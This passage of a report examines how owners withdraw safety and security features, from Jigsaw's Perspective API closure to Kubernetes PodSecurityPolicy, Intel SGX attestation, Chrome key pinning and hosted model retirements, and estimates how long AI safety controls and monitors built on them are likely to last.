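After 31 December, nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore. Old versions of Perspective are already unavailable, so researchers can't reproduce a score from 2020. But they can still run two sets of replies from different years through the same version and see which is more toxic. Once the service closes, they won't be able to settle a disputed comparison unless someone has already scored both sets with the same version.

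Researchers will also be unable to investigate suspected biases by experiment. At present they can change one word in a sentence, such as the name of a religion, and see how the score changes. Jigsaw never published enough about the people who labelled its training data for outsiders to work out the cause of a bias from documents alone.

To preserve what it could, the survey team scored 77 public datasets and benchmarks between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and published the results. The archive has scores for 5.9 million pieces of text on six qualities, including toxicity, insult and threat. About 4% of the team's requests failed, mostly for text in languages that Perspective doesn't support. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so anyone can compare that dataset's scores from 2020 and 2026 with the 2023 scores that Cohere Labs keeps public.

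The archive will be most useful for calibrating a replacement. Suppose a website blocks comments that Perspective scores at 0.8 or above, and 6,000 of 100,000 archived comments reach that score. The website can run its new classifier on the same 100,000 comments and choose the threshold that also blocks 6,000. If only 4,500 comments are in both groups, the new classifier will let through 1,500 that the old filter blocked, and a moderator can read some of them to see whether that matters.

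The archive has several limitations:

- It can't score new text, so it can't show how a model released in 2027 compares with one from 2022.
- Almost a third of its records come from one English dataset, CivilComments.
- It contains scores and record numbers but not the text itself, for reasons of privacy and copyright. Users have to get the text from the original datasets, and some of the posts may have disappeared.
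- Because Perspective has no version numbers, the team could record only the time of each request. Jigsaw could have updated the scorer during those three months without anyone knowing.

The work also took a long time. The team averaged about 62,000 texts a day, and at that pace someone starting at the beginning of December would finish fewer than 2 million before the closure.

### Which problems came from depending on Jigsaw?

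The survey argues that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools instead of borrowing a company's. The closure and the silent retraining support this argument well. If Perspective had been an open model, researchers could have kept every version they used. A dispute about a 2021 result would have been easy to settle, and Jigsaw's decision to stop would have ended only the updates.

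Other problems would probably have been much the same with an open tool. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention and can be biased against vulnerable minorities. Academic classifiers also flag African-American English too often. These errors come from the training data and from judging a comment without its context, so they don't depend on who owns the model.

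It was also researchers, not Jigsaw, who chose to apply Perspective to kinds of text it had never been tested on, to use a threshold of 0.7 without explanation, and to grade a model with the tool that had filtered its training data. An open classifier would have allowed all of this. It might even have encouraged the last practice, since a developer can run one on a huge training set without asking for a larger quota.

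HELM shows how results can be incompatible even when the scorer stays the same. It generated five replies to each prompt instead of the usual 25, and it used Perspective's score for the first section of a reply instead of the standard score for the whole reply. So version numbers would not have made its results comparable with those of other papers.

Unexplained bias falls in between. An open tool could have had the same biases, but researchers with full records of who labelled the data and what instructions they had could have looked for the cause and tried to fix it.

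The survey acknowledges that its evidence may make Perspective look unusually bad. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, much of its training data and its own tests for bias, which made faults easier to find. Its closed competitors have published much less, so nobody knows whether they are any better.

An open tool would also need somebody to keep improving it. A copy of Perspective saved in 2020 would have given repeatable scores, but it would also have kept giving the football club a score of 0.87.

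### What a successor would need

The survey team proposes ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Every result records the exact version of the model, dataset and measure. |
| Validity | The developers state what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable. |
| Context | The tool can take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. |
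| Uncertainty | The score reflects how far people agree that a text is toxic. |
| Languages | The developers test each language separately and publish the results. |
| Independence | The tool is open, no company controls it, and it is separate from the systems it grades. |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the model, its training data and the labelling instructions. |
| Legitimacy | The communities that abuse affects help to define toxicity, and disagreements stay on record. |
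| Accountability | Independent auditors keep checking the tool and publish what they find and what changed. |
| Sustainability | Several institutions pay for it, so one of them can leave without ending the service. |

The requirements for reproducibility, independence and sustainability deal most directly with withdrawal. The independence requirement combines the separate questions of who controls a tool and whether the developer also used it on the model being tested. If a developer uses the same tool for filtering and grading, the results can be circular even when no company controls the tool. A company's tool can still give a fair test of a model that has no other connection to it.

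Some requirements conflict with privacy. To judge a comment in context, the tool needs information about the writer, the target and their earlier conversation. Publishing details about the people who labelled the data could also expose them. The survey acknowledges both problems but doesn't solve them.

The team thinks no available classifier both gives reproducible results and has a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. The team criticises OpenAI's moderation endpoint because the model behind its alias can change, although users can pin the dated version instead. Open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful content, but users who write different definitions measure different things.

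This verdict is a little harsh on guard models. A research group can save the model, publish its instructions and test them on human-labelled examples. Others could then repeat the measurement exactly for as long as they can run the model. The group would have to do this work itself and would still lack a shared definition, but it would no longer depend on an owner's goodwill. The team itself recommends open models with clear versions for new projects until a proper successor exists.

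The ten requirements are untested. The team derived them from the failures of a single tool, has not built anything that meets them and does not estimate the cost. It also acknowledges that the requirements mainly reflect researchers' priorities and may miss those of moderators and people who receive abuse.

### How Dynabench outlived its owner's involvement

Dynabench is a platform where people write examples to fool an AI model, and researchers then use the examples to test and improve other models. Facebook's AI research group launched it. It had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples by the time MLCommons, an engineering consortium with members from industry and universities, set up a group to develop it further. The project moved to MLCommons in 2022, and its old code page, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, directs contributors to the new one. MLCommons later combined Dynabench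 with a related data-quality project under one working group.

The survey team presents this as what Jigsaw could have done with Perspective. The comparison is fair for the code and data, but Dynabench was already open source and far smaller. A new owner of Perspective would have had to pay for a free service that was answering hundreds of millions of requests a day in 2021. Publishers with a commercial interest in it might have paid for some of this, but the team found no lasting way to fund such a tool, and research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance.

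Jigsaw could release the model without running the service. The team asks Jigsaw to publish the versions for each language, the labelling instructions and the remaining data on scores, and says this would cost very little. That may be optimistic, because Google would have to check who owns the data and whether the model reveals anything private. Abusive users could also study the published model to learn how to get past it, which would matter to any website still using it. But researchers could use the final version to repeat old comparisons. Jigsaw could release the model after 31 December, even years later, as long as it keeps a copy.

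## Why have owners withdrawn security features, and with how much notice?

Most controls on AI systems are only a few years old, so the best evidence about withdrawals comes from older security software. In the nine cases below, owners gave anywhere from no notice to well over a year.

| Feature and owner | Notice | Withdrawal | Stated reason | Replacement | Users who did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
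| PodSecurityPolicy, limits on containers (Kubernetes) | 6 April 2021 | 23 August 2022 | Confusing and easy to misconfigure | A simpler built-in check | Had to turn it off before upgrading on Google's cloud |
| Public key pinning, a check on websites' certificates (Google Chrome) | 27 October 2017 | January 2019 | Little used, and could make sites unreachable | Public logs of certificates | Their sites worked, but without the check |
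| EMET, extra protection for Windows programs (Microsoft) | November 2016 | 31 July 2018 | Unproven against modern attacks, and unreliable for some users | Protections built into Windows 10 | Kept an unpatched tool, or lost it in a Windows 10 update |
| SGX on consumer chips (Intel) | An entry in a data sheet | From the 11th generation of Core chips | None when a customer asked | SGX on server chips | Kept it until they bought a newer computer |
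| SGX's older attestation service (Intel) | Test access limited from 29 September 2024 | 2 April 2025 | Newer chips use another method | The newer method | Could no longer use the service to check a chip |
| Docker Content Trust, signature checks on software (Docker) | 29 July 2025 | Due 8 December 2026 | Unmaintained and little used | Newer signing tools | Downloads that require its signatures will fail |
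| Public grsecurity patches for Linux (Open Source Security) | 26 April 2017 | The same day | To work on newer defences | A paid subscription | Stayed on patches for an ageing version of Linux |
| Device management in parental control apps (Apple) | 30 days, by Apple's account | 2018–19, partly reversed in June 2019 | Risk to privacy and security | Apple's own Screen Time | Apps disappeared from the App Store |
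| Free access to Twitter's API (Twitter) | 2 February 2023 | Announced for 9 February 2023 | Abuse by bots | Paid access | Had to pay or stop |

### From no notice to three years

Grsecurity is a set of patches that make the Linux kernel harder to attack. Open Source Security had given the patches away for 16 years when it announced in *Passing the Baton* (2017) that it would patch versions after Linux 4.9 only for subscribers. The change took effect that day, and according to grsecurity's FAQ, the company had already removed the public patches from its download page.

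Arch Linux, which distributed the patches to its users, ended official support the next day. Micay (2017) explained in *End of official PaX and grsecurity support in Arch Linux* that keeping the old packages would have meant distributing software with known vulnerabilities. In *RIP hardened-sources*, a post to a mailing list for Gentoo, another Linux distribution, Luis complained that the hardened kernel had vanished without warning and asked whether anyone had the time and knowledge to maintain parts of it.

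Twitter gave developers a week's notice before ending free access to its API. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Twitter announced the change on 2 February 2023 and set the cutoff for 9 February. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous October, blamed scammers who could cheaply set up 100,000 bots, in a post reproduced by Social Media Today (2023). Fortune (2023) described the new charge for API access as part of Twitter's search for revenue.

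Block Party, a tool that filtered harassment out of people's Twitter notifications, lasted until May because it had a separate contract for free access. When that contract expired, Twitter asked for $42,000 a month, according to TIME. On 30 May, Block Party (2023) told its users that the filters would stop the next day and that most other safety tools built on Twitter had already closed. Its founder, Tracy Chou, thought Twitter had aimed its prices at companies that wanted data to train AI models. A tool that looks for abuse also has to read many posts, so it faced the same prices.

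Docker has moved much more slowly with Docker Content Trust, which lets people check who published a container image (a packaged program) and whether anyone has altered it. Docker (2025) gave the first notice on 29 July 2025, and Docker (2026) set the full shutdown for 8 December 2026, 497 days later. In between, it scheduled four outages of four hours each so that teams still using the service would notice in time to act. Signing was to fail in July and checking in August, so publishers would be warned before the people who download their software.

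After the shutdown, downloads that require a signature will fail. Docker's quickest remedy is to turn off the requirement, which restores the downloads but removes the check. A team in a hurry could easily do this without replacing the check.

Azure customers have more time to replace the same feature. Microsoft deprecated Docker Content Trust in its own registry on 31 March 2025 and will remove it on 31 March 2028. Each owner decides when to remove the feature, so a developer can't tell when it will stop working just from knowing that the technology is obsolete.

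Owners also change the dates on which they plan to withdraw features. Microsoft planned to end support for EMET, a free tool that blocked common ways of exploiting bugs in Windows programs, on 27 January 2017, but extended support by 18 months because of customer feedback, according to its *EMET* (2016). Microsoft (2017) then announced a replacement built into Windows 10, also citing customer feedback. The update that added the replacement automatically deleted EMET to avoid conflicts, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

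### PodSecurityPolicy and its simpler replacement

Kubernetes is open-source software for running containers across a group of computers, called a cluster. It runs them in units called pods. A pod's settings can give it full control of the computer it runs on, but Kubernetes' ordinary permission rules determine only who can create a pod and don't check its settings. Without a further check, anyone who can create a pod may be able to take over the computer. A company that lets an AI agent start its own containers would also need such a check.

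PodSecurityPolicy had been part of Kubernetes since 2016. An administrator wrote policies, and Kubernetes rejected any new pod that broke them. It could also fill in safer settings for some pods.

Kubernetes announced in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (2021) that it would remove PodSecurityPolicy. Nearly everyone who tried to use the feature found it confusing, and administrators could easily grant broader permissions than they meant to. One cause was that Kubernetes would admit a pod if either the person creating it or the account it ran under had permission to use a suitable policy, so someone with few permissions could benefit from an account that had more.

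The feature was also hard to introduce. If an administrator turned it on before writing any policies, Kubernetes rejected every pod, and there was no trial mode to show in advance which pods a policy would block. Kubernetes could therefore never turn it on by default. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022) adds that the feature frequently broke because too few people tested new features alongside it.

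Its replacement, Pod Security Admission, offers three standards. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" blocks the more dangerous settings, and "restricted" follows security best practice. The developers had found that most users needed only two or three policies. An administrator chooses a standard for each namespace, a named section of a cluster, and can introduce the new version gradually.

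PodSecurityPolicy let administrators control details such as which kinds of storage a pod could use, and set different rules for different groups. The Kubernetes project warned people with many policies that they would probably find the replacement too limiting, and suggested that they spend the next year evaluating tools from other projects, such as Kyverno and Gatekeeper. Switching to one of these would preserve their detailed rules but make the control depend on another owner as well.

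Kubernetes users had 504 days between the notice and version 1.25, the first release without PodSecurityPolicy. The replacement became stable only in version 1.25, so no release had both PodSecurityPolicy and a stable replacement. Teams that waited for the stable replacement could stay on an older version for a while, because the Kubernetes project expected nearly two years to pass before every supported version lacked PodSecurityPolicy. Even so, the time for testing was much shorter than the notice period.

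PodSecurityPolicy blocked new pods when it had no policies, but removing it could leave a cluster unprotected. Google Cloud's *PodSecurityPolicy deprecation* tells customers to disable the feature before they upgrade to version 1.25. If an administrator does only that, the cluster will run normally but accept pods with dangerous settings.

### SGX and attestation

An AI developer who runs a model in a rented data centre has to put the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, on somebody else's computers. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who controls the operating system could then copy them from memory.

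Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, address this problem with enclaves. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor keeps closed to other software, including the operating system. The developer still needs to know that the program asking for the weights is in a real enclave and has not been altered. Remote attestation supplies that evidence:

1. The developer sends the enclave a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
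2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the code in the enclave.
3. The machine returns a report containing the fingerprint and the number, signed with a key that traces back to a genuine Intel chip.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
5. If everything matches, the developer opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and sends the key that unlocks the weights.

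The purpose of the process is the last step, which delivers secrets to the enclave. Intel gives passwords and other sensitive data as examples. If a cloud employee added code to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the enclave would never receive the key.

Attestation can also help outsiders verify a computation. Suppose an auditor approves a program that runs 500 safety tests on a model. If the program includes the test results and a fingerprint of the model in the signed report, the auditor can confirm that this program produced those results with that model, without seeing the weights. The auditor can't tell from the report whether the tests were any good, or whether the company uses the same model elsewhere. Intel (2026) now promotes the broader approach, confidential computing, as protection for sensitive AI workloads.

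Intel withdrew SGX from consumer chips with little explanation. On Intel's support forum, a user called Virgil2019 noticed that 11th-generation processors no longer had SGX and asked whether Intel was giving up on it. Intel's representative would not comment on future plans but confirmed that server processors still supported it. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* reports that the notice for the 12th generation was an entry in a table on page 51 of a 184-page data sheet. The copy protection on 4K Blu-ray discs required SGX, so the discs would not play on computers with the new chips.

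Hackaday also mentioned the many vulnerabilities that researchers had found in SGX. These may have influenced Intel, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Intel kept SGX on its Xeon server chips. In *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*, Maruccia (2023) reported that Intel was still developing SGX for Xeon and had just disclosed five more vulnerabilities.

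Existing chips keep their enclaves when a new generation lacks them, so the control disappears gradually as people replace their computers. A developer could keep running SGX software on a ninth-generation desktop but could not move it to a 13th-generation one. Anyone who had planned to protect a model on customers' own PCs would have had fewer suitable machines every year.

Intel's second withdrawal took effect on a single day, 2 April 2025, when it closed the online service that checked each chip's report under EPID, the older form of attestation. Intel had limited access to the service's test environment on 29 September 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*. After the closure, enclaves on the older chips could still run and keep their memory private, but step 4 no longer worked. A careful developer would then withhold the key, and the model would not start. If a chip supports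 only EPID, the fix is a new computer, which takes longer to obtain than a software update.

In 2022 Intel explained that data centre customers had moved to a newer method, DCAP, because it gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel. The old service therefore closed partly for an unusual reason, which was that its users wanted to depend less on its owner. With DCAP, a company can run its own attestation service. Intel also offers a hosted one and has since added trial support for some AMD chips.

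They still depend partly on Intel, because DCAP needs certificates that Intel issues for its chips. Intel has also been retiring old versions of the service that supplies these certificates. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced that the end date for these versions would move from 31 October 2025 to 30 April 2026. In the meantime, each response from them included a deprecation message that software could check for automatically.

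### Apple and the parental control apps

Companies use mobile device management (MDM) to control their employees' phones remotely. For years, parental control apps used MDM to let parents block apps and websites on a child's iPhone. The US House Judiciary Committee, which investigated Apple's control of its App Store, cited New York Times reporting that Apple had approved hundreds of updates to these apps.

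In 2018 Apple announced Screen Time, a feature in iOS 12 for limiting phone use. It then began removing competing apps, and by April 2019 it had removed 11 of the 17 most popular, according to a New York Times count cited in *Apple’s Crackdown on Parental Control Apps* (Reisinger, 2019). Apple kept mobile device management (MDM) because businesses needed it, and withdrew only these developers' permission to use it.

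Apple defended the removals in *The facts about parental control apps* (2019). MDM could give an app's maker access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history, and Apple considered this far too risky for a consumer product. It denied that competition played any part in the removals. Apple had started looking into these apps' use of MDM in early 2017 and changed its rules in the middle of that year, well before it announced Screen Time.

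Apple said it had given developers 30 days to submit an updated app, but one developer, in a report quoted by Tsai, said the removal came with no warning. Both could be true of different apps. Even 30 days was little time to rebuild an app without the technology it relied on, and Apple did not then offer outside developers the functions that Screen Time used. One developer told Apple that it had spent more than $200,000 on its app and another $30,000 fixing the problem Apple had identified, before learning that Apple would no longer support parental control apps in the store.

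Two of the companies, Qustodio and Kidslox, complained to the European Commission. On 3 June 2019 Apple partly reversed its decision. Its *Updates to the App Store Review Guidelines* (2019) allowed parental control apps to use MDM "in limited cases", if their makers requested permission and promised not to sell, use or disclose the data. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Apple reinstated many apps on the day news broke of a possible US antitrust investigation. OurPact, one of the best-known apps, was back in July (Tsai, *Apple Reverses Course on MDM and Parental Control Apps*, 2019).

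The committee concluded that Apple had used privacy as an excuse to exclude rivals. Its best evidence is that Apple's remedy was a promise in a privacy policy, which doesn't change what MDM can technically do. One developer said that almost nothing had changed on the technical side. Apple could have asked for the same promise without removing anything.

The evidence about Apple's motive is weaker. A marketing executive called the newspaper's report "quite incriminating" and asked whether it was true. The communications team asked Tim Cook, the chief executive, to approve a "narrative" about protecting children's privacy. These emails are about handling the publicity, so they don't show why Apple had acted. The privacy risk was real. The 2017 rule change also supports Apple's account, although strict enforcement began only after Apple had its own product.

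Model providers have a similar conflict of interest. They can read the full reasoning that they hide from customers, so a provider that sold its own monitor would have better information than any rival. Preventing copying is a good enough reason to hide the reasoning, but an outside company whose monitor stopped working would find it hard to tell whether the provider had acted for that reason or to favor its own product.

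### How the reason affects the notice

The reasons fall into five groups, though several cases belong in more than one:

- The feature was unsafe, unreliable or little used. This was the main argument against PodSecurityPolicy, public key pinning and EMET.
- Something better existed. Intel had a newer form of attestation, and Docker could point to several newer signing tools.
- It cost too much to provide free. Twitter wanted revenue, and grsecurity's developers wanted to spend their time on newer defences.
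- It competed with the owner's product, as the parental control apps did.
- A government demanded something. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in the UK after such a demand, and a US order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5.

Owners generally gave the most notice for features they considered weak. PodSecurityPolicy, key pinning, EMET and Docker Content Trust each lasted more than a year after its owner announced the withdrawal. When the reason was money, competition or a government order, users got at most 30 days' notice and sometimes none. Perspective API is an exception, since Google gave almost a year's notice before closing the free service.

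A plausible explanation is that a flawed feature few people use costs its owner little to keep for another year, whereas every month of free access cost Twitter money it didn't have. A government order may allow no delay. If the pattern holds more widely, a feature that works well could disappear faster than a bad one, because its owner's reason for withdrawing it will probably be unrelated to quality.

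### When removing a protection makes people safer

Owners have a good argument for removing some security features, such as public key pinning. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which any of many organisations can issue. An attacker who tricks one of them can get a certificate for somebody else's site. Pinning let a site specify which cryptographic keys browsers should accept in future, so that they would reject the attacker's certificate even though it looked valid.

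Key pinning was dangerous to use. A site that pinned the wrong keys, or lost the right ones, could lock out its own visitors. An attacker with a false certificate for a site could also pin their own keys, and browsers would then reject the real site, even if it had never used pinning. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, knew of no such attack, but cited a survey that found only 375 of the million most popular sites using pinning. The rest were exposed to this risk without getting any protection from the feature.

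According to Redmond Channel Partner (2016), Microsoft admitted that its security tool EMET connected to Windows in ways the system's designers had never intended, which made some users' computers slower or less reliable. Old security code also takes up engineers' time and can contain vulnerabilities of its own.

This argument is about the average user, but the people who had chosen the feature could end up worse off. When Palmer proposed removing pinning, several people objected that the replacement did a different job. It relied on public logs of certificates, which a site's owner could search for false ones. Pinning blocked an attack immediately, but with the logs somebody had to notice the false certificate, report it and wait for browsers to stop accepting it. One commenter doubted that anybody would check the logs for a small site.

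Palmer had also written that no website would stop working. Within four hours, a reader gave cyph.com as a counterexample, because it had built a security mechanism on an unusual use of pinning. Another Chrome engineer, Ryan Sleevi, replied that the mechanism mostly relied on quirks of a different deprecated feature and didn't really need pinning. Sleevi may well have been right, but the exchange shows that an owner can know very little about what others have built on its features.

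Chrome kept a built-in list of pinned keys for Google and a few other sites, including Facebook and Dropbox. Rick Byers, who also worked on the browser, was uneasy about keeping pinning for them while removing it for everyone else. Sleevi explained that the list could be removed once every public certificate appeared in the logs. Chrome's developers expected to remove the general feature in version 69, but it lasted until version 72.

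When Microsoft retired EMET, people who could not upgrade Windows had the most to lose. Softpedia's *Microsoft plans to retire EMET in July 2018* (2016) reported an objection from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, that a Windows 7 computer with EMET could in some cases be more secure than one running Windows 10. Microsoft's advice to upgrade was sound for most people, but it didn't help organisations whose software ran only on Windows 7.

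Counting users is a poor way to judge the value of a safety feature. PodSecurityPolicy was less popular than it might have been because its design made it impossible to turn on by default. A protection may also have few users because few people face the threat. If an AI provider counted the requests that used prefilling, safety testers would account for a tiny share, and the provider would learn nothing from the count about what the testers had found.

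### Is a widely used feature too important to remove?

Some developers think a feature is safe from withdrawal once enough people rely on it. In a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, mike_hearn argued that Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, was "not going anywhere" because Chrome depended on it. If Apple broke Seatbelt without coordination, mike_hearn said, it would also break Chrome and risk lawsuits and trouble with an important business partner. Willison, who had called Seatbelt deprecated, accepted that only `sandbox-exec` was.

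As a prediction about Seatbelt, this has held up so far. macOS 27 dropped only Apple's ready-made profiles, and Chrome writes its own.

The argument is less reassuring for the makers of coding agents. It rules out a sudden, uncoordinated removal, but Apple could agree on a substitute with Google and then restrict Seatbelt for everyone else. Codex might then stop working even though Chrome would be unaffected. In the same discussion, mike_hearn warned that using Seatbelt correctly takes expert knowledge of macOS internals, which change with every release. Google can employ people to keep up with those changes, but a small company may not be able to.

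As a general rule, the claim is false:

- The copy protection on 4K Blu-ray discs needed SGX, so Intel's decision affected film studios and makers of player software, not just hobbyists. Intel removed it from consumer chips anyway.
- PodSecurityPolicy was in routine production use, according to Nesbitt-Smith (2023), although it had never got past the beta stage. Kubernetes still removed it.
- Apple acted against most of the leading parental control apps, and their popularity with parents did not prevent it.
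- Google is closing Perspective API at the end of this month, although publishers and researchers have relied on it heavily.

Heavy use did sometimes delay a withdrawal or lead to a better outcome. Microsoft gave EMET's users another 18 months and then built them a replacement. Public pressure helped restore the parental control apps. Intel kept SGX on servers, where its customers are large companies that pay for it. The number of users seems to matter less than whether the owner needs those users or is itself a user of the feature.

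Where a feature is kept may also affect how suddenly it can be withdrawn. Kees Cook, a security engineer at Google, responded to the loss of grsecurity by urging developers to get such protections into the main Linux kernel, since separate versions "might disappear at any time". His comment is in a mailing-list thread started by Cegiełka (2017), *It looks like there will be no more public versions of PaX*. Many companies support the main kernel, so no single one can withdraw a feature on the day it announces the decision.

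These cases show that owners can remove even widely used features, but not how often they do. The table includes only withdrawn features, so it would look the same if a thousand others had survived. For example, `sandbox-exec` is still available more than nine years after Apple marked it as deprecated. Estimating how likely a feature is to be withdrawn requires counting the surviving features too.

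## How long can such a control be expected to last?

In 2013 the journalist Charles Arthur looked at 39 services that Google had closed and found that they had run for an average of 1,459 days, or about four years. His list, like the past withdrawals above, left out services that were still running.

Gwern Branwen's *Predicting Google closures* also included products that were still running. Branwen listed 350 Google products launched before April 2013, of which 123 had closed or had a closing date, and applied survival analysis, which can account for products that have not yet closed. A two-year-old product that is still running counts as having survived two years, and then drops out of the calculation. The estimated median lifespan is 2,824 days, or 7.7 years, nearly twice Arthur's average.

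If Google closed products at a constant rate, a median of 7.7 years would mean a rate of about 9% a year. A cruder estimate, which divides the 123 closures by the total of about 1,450 years that the 350 products had run, gives 8.5% a year.

The real closure rate was higher for young products and seemed to level off after about five and a half years. Branwen warns that this may have little to do with age, because the oldest products came from a period when Google launched far fewer products. Products connected with social networking closed at nearly twice the rate of others. Products that made money directly seemed to last a little longer, but the difference could be due to chance.

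Branwen also used the model to predict whether 15 well-known products would last another five years. The predictions implied that about 11 would survive, and 14 did. The model therefore somewhat underestimated how many famous products would last, though 15 is a small sample.

The 9% figure suits a free hosted service such as Perspective API, which will have lasted more than nine years when it closes. It is probably too high for a security feature that the owner needs for its own products, such as Apple's Seatbelt. For any control, the figure is too low in one respect, because Branwen counted a product as still running even if Google had closed it to new users or removed major functions, and either change could stop a control from working.

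### After a deprecation notice

Studies of software libraries show whether features tend to keep working after their owners deprecate them. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) followed 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes by running the same code on successive releases. In 569 cases (69%), the code still worked in the release that announced the deprecation. The other 31% had no working grace period. By August 2025, only 77 of the 830 still worked and retained their original source code.

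These figures probably overstate the danger for other kinds of feature. The study by He and Xiao included only items whose developers had named a replacement, and having a replacement makes removal easier. But users of a hosted service, unlike those of a Python library, can't keep an old version.

Other owners leave deprecated features in place for much longer. According to *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026), many deprecated Android functions remain in use for years. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) cites earlier research finding that owners don't always remove what they deprecate, and sometimes remove things they never deprecated. Deprecation therefore raises the risk, but how much depends heavily on the owner.

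A single long-lived feature is weak evidence that its owner rarely withdraws features. Apple's `sandbox-exec` has lasted nearly ten years since its deprecation, but even a feature with a 20% chance of being withdrawn each year would have about a 14% chance of lasting that long.

### Hosted models run to a timetable

Model versions have much shorter lives. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, rechecked Siddiqui's earlier census of 22 retired models from three providers. Half had lasted less than about 16 months, and the range was 4 to 40 months. The census has the same flaw as Arthur's list, since it leaves out models that are still available.

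Counting the models that are still available changes little for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven Claude models with 2025 dates in their names. Anthropic has already retired five of them, which lasted between 12 and 14 months from those dates. Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027, and only Haiku 4.5 has no fixed retirement date.

A Claude model is fairly unlikely to be withdrawn in its first year, but likely to be withdrawn within months after that, so a constant yearly rate describes the pattern badly. Anyone who builds a monitor on a Claude model should plan to replace the model about once a year. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, and the same model can last longer on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

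Some models last only weeks. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 as a finished product, not a preview. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A monitor built on 3.7 Flash would have kept returning verdicts, but they would have come from a model its operator might never have tested.

### From a yearly rate to the life of a control

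For features without a timetable, a constant rate is a reasonable starting point. Let λ (lambda) be the yearly withdrawal rate. The probability that a feature still serves its control after *t* years is then:

*p*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

At a rate of 5% a year, about 95% of features survive the first year, about 95% of those survive the second, and so on. If a control needs *k* features, each with the same rate, and owners withdraw them independently, the probability that all of them survive is:

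exp(−*k*λ*t*)

If a control depends on five features, each withdrawn at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that all five remain after three years is exp(−5 × 0.05 × 3) = exp(−0.75), or about 47%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for security features. The table shows how much the result changes with the rate.

| Yearly rate per feature | One feature survives three years | All five survive three years |
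|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 86% |
| 5% | 86% | 47% |
| 9% (Google's products) | 76% | 26% |

A control that needs five features is much more fragile than any one of them, even if all five have the same withdrawal rate. If the rates differ, they can be added, so the least durable feature largely determines how long the control lasts. If one of the five is a hosted model version, the chance that all five last three years is close to zero, however stable the others are.

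If an owner withdraws a feature, the team may be able to replace it and keep the control. The 47% is the chance that the team won't need a replacement within three years.

### How long the system goes unprotected

If a team acts on the notice, the gap in protection is the time needed to replace the control minus the notice period, or zero if the notice period is longer. A team that misses the notice has a longer gap, especially if the control fails open.

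Suppose a substitute takes 90 days to build and test, and a team that missed the notice would need another 40 days to discover that a control had failed open.

| Notice | Gap if the team acts at once | Gap if it misses the notice and the control fails closed | Gap if it misses the notice and the control fails open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 0 days | 90 days | 130 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 90 days | 130 days |
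| 14 days | 76 days | 90 days | 130 days |

In the third column, the AI system is off for 90 days. In the last, it runs without protection for more than four months, however long the notice is. At a 5% withdrawal rate, a 130-day gap averages 6.5 unprotected days a year, but most years would have none and one would have all 130.

Developers often miss the deadline for replacing a retired model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the retirement was announced.

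A late change doesn't always mean an application was broken. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed only 40% as repairs to a working product. Some of the other applications may not have been in use. But Kim could not count projects that never switched. A company may also look after a safety monitor better or worse than a volunteer looks after a hobby project.

Longer notice seems to help, but the evidence is not entirely clear. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API interface, only about one change in seven was late. For Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, nearly nine in ten changes were late. For four OpenAI notices of about six months, between 59% and 97% of changes were late. Developers may also have planned earlier for the Assistants API change because it required them to rewrite code rather than change a model's name.

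Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring models. In 2025 it gave about six months for some models, but every retirement date it has announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. A team that needs 90 days would now have a gap of about a month even if it started immediately.

Replacement time also varies with how the team has used the model. Kim found that the median change added 6 lines of code for applications that only sent prompts, and 693 for those whose developers had trained the model further, as teams do when they customise a guard model.

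In 8% of the genuine migrations that the two readers checked, the application had hidden the failure. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A monitor with the same mistake could label every action harmless.

### A second implementation

A team can reduce the chance of a gap by running a second control that does the same job with different features. Suppose each control has a withdrawal rate of 5% a year and takes half a year to replace, and the features' owners give no notice.

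1. The chance that one of the two goes first is 5% + 5% = 10% a year.
2. The chance that the other also goes during the following half-year is 5% × ½ = 2.5%.
3. Together these give 10% × 2.5% = 0.25% a year, or about once in 400 years.

With a single control, the figure was once in 20 years.

This result depends on the withdrawals being independent. Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta factor, the share of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes this as the most basic method. The method assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group at once.

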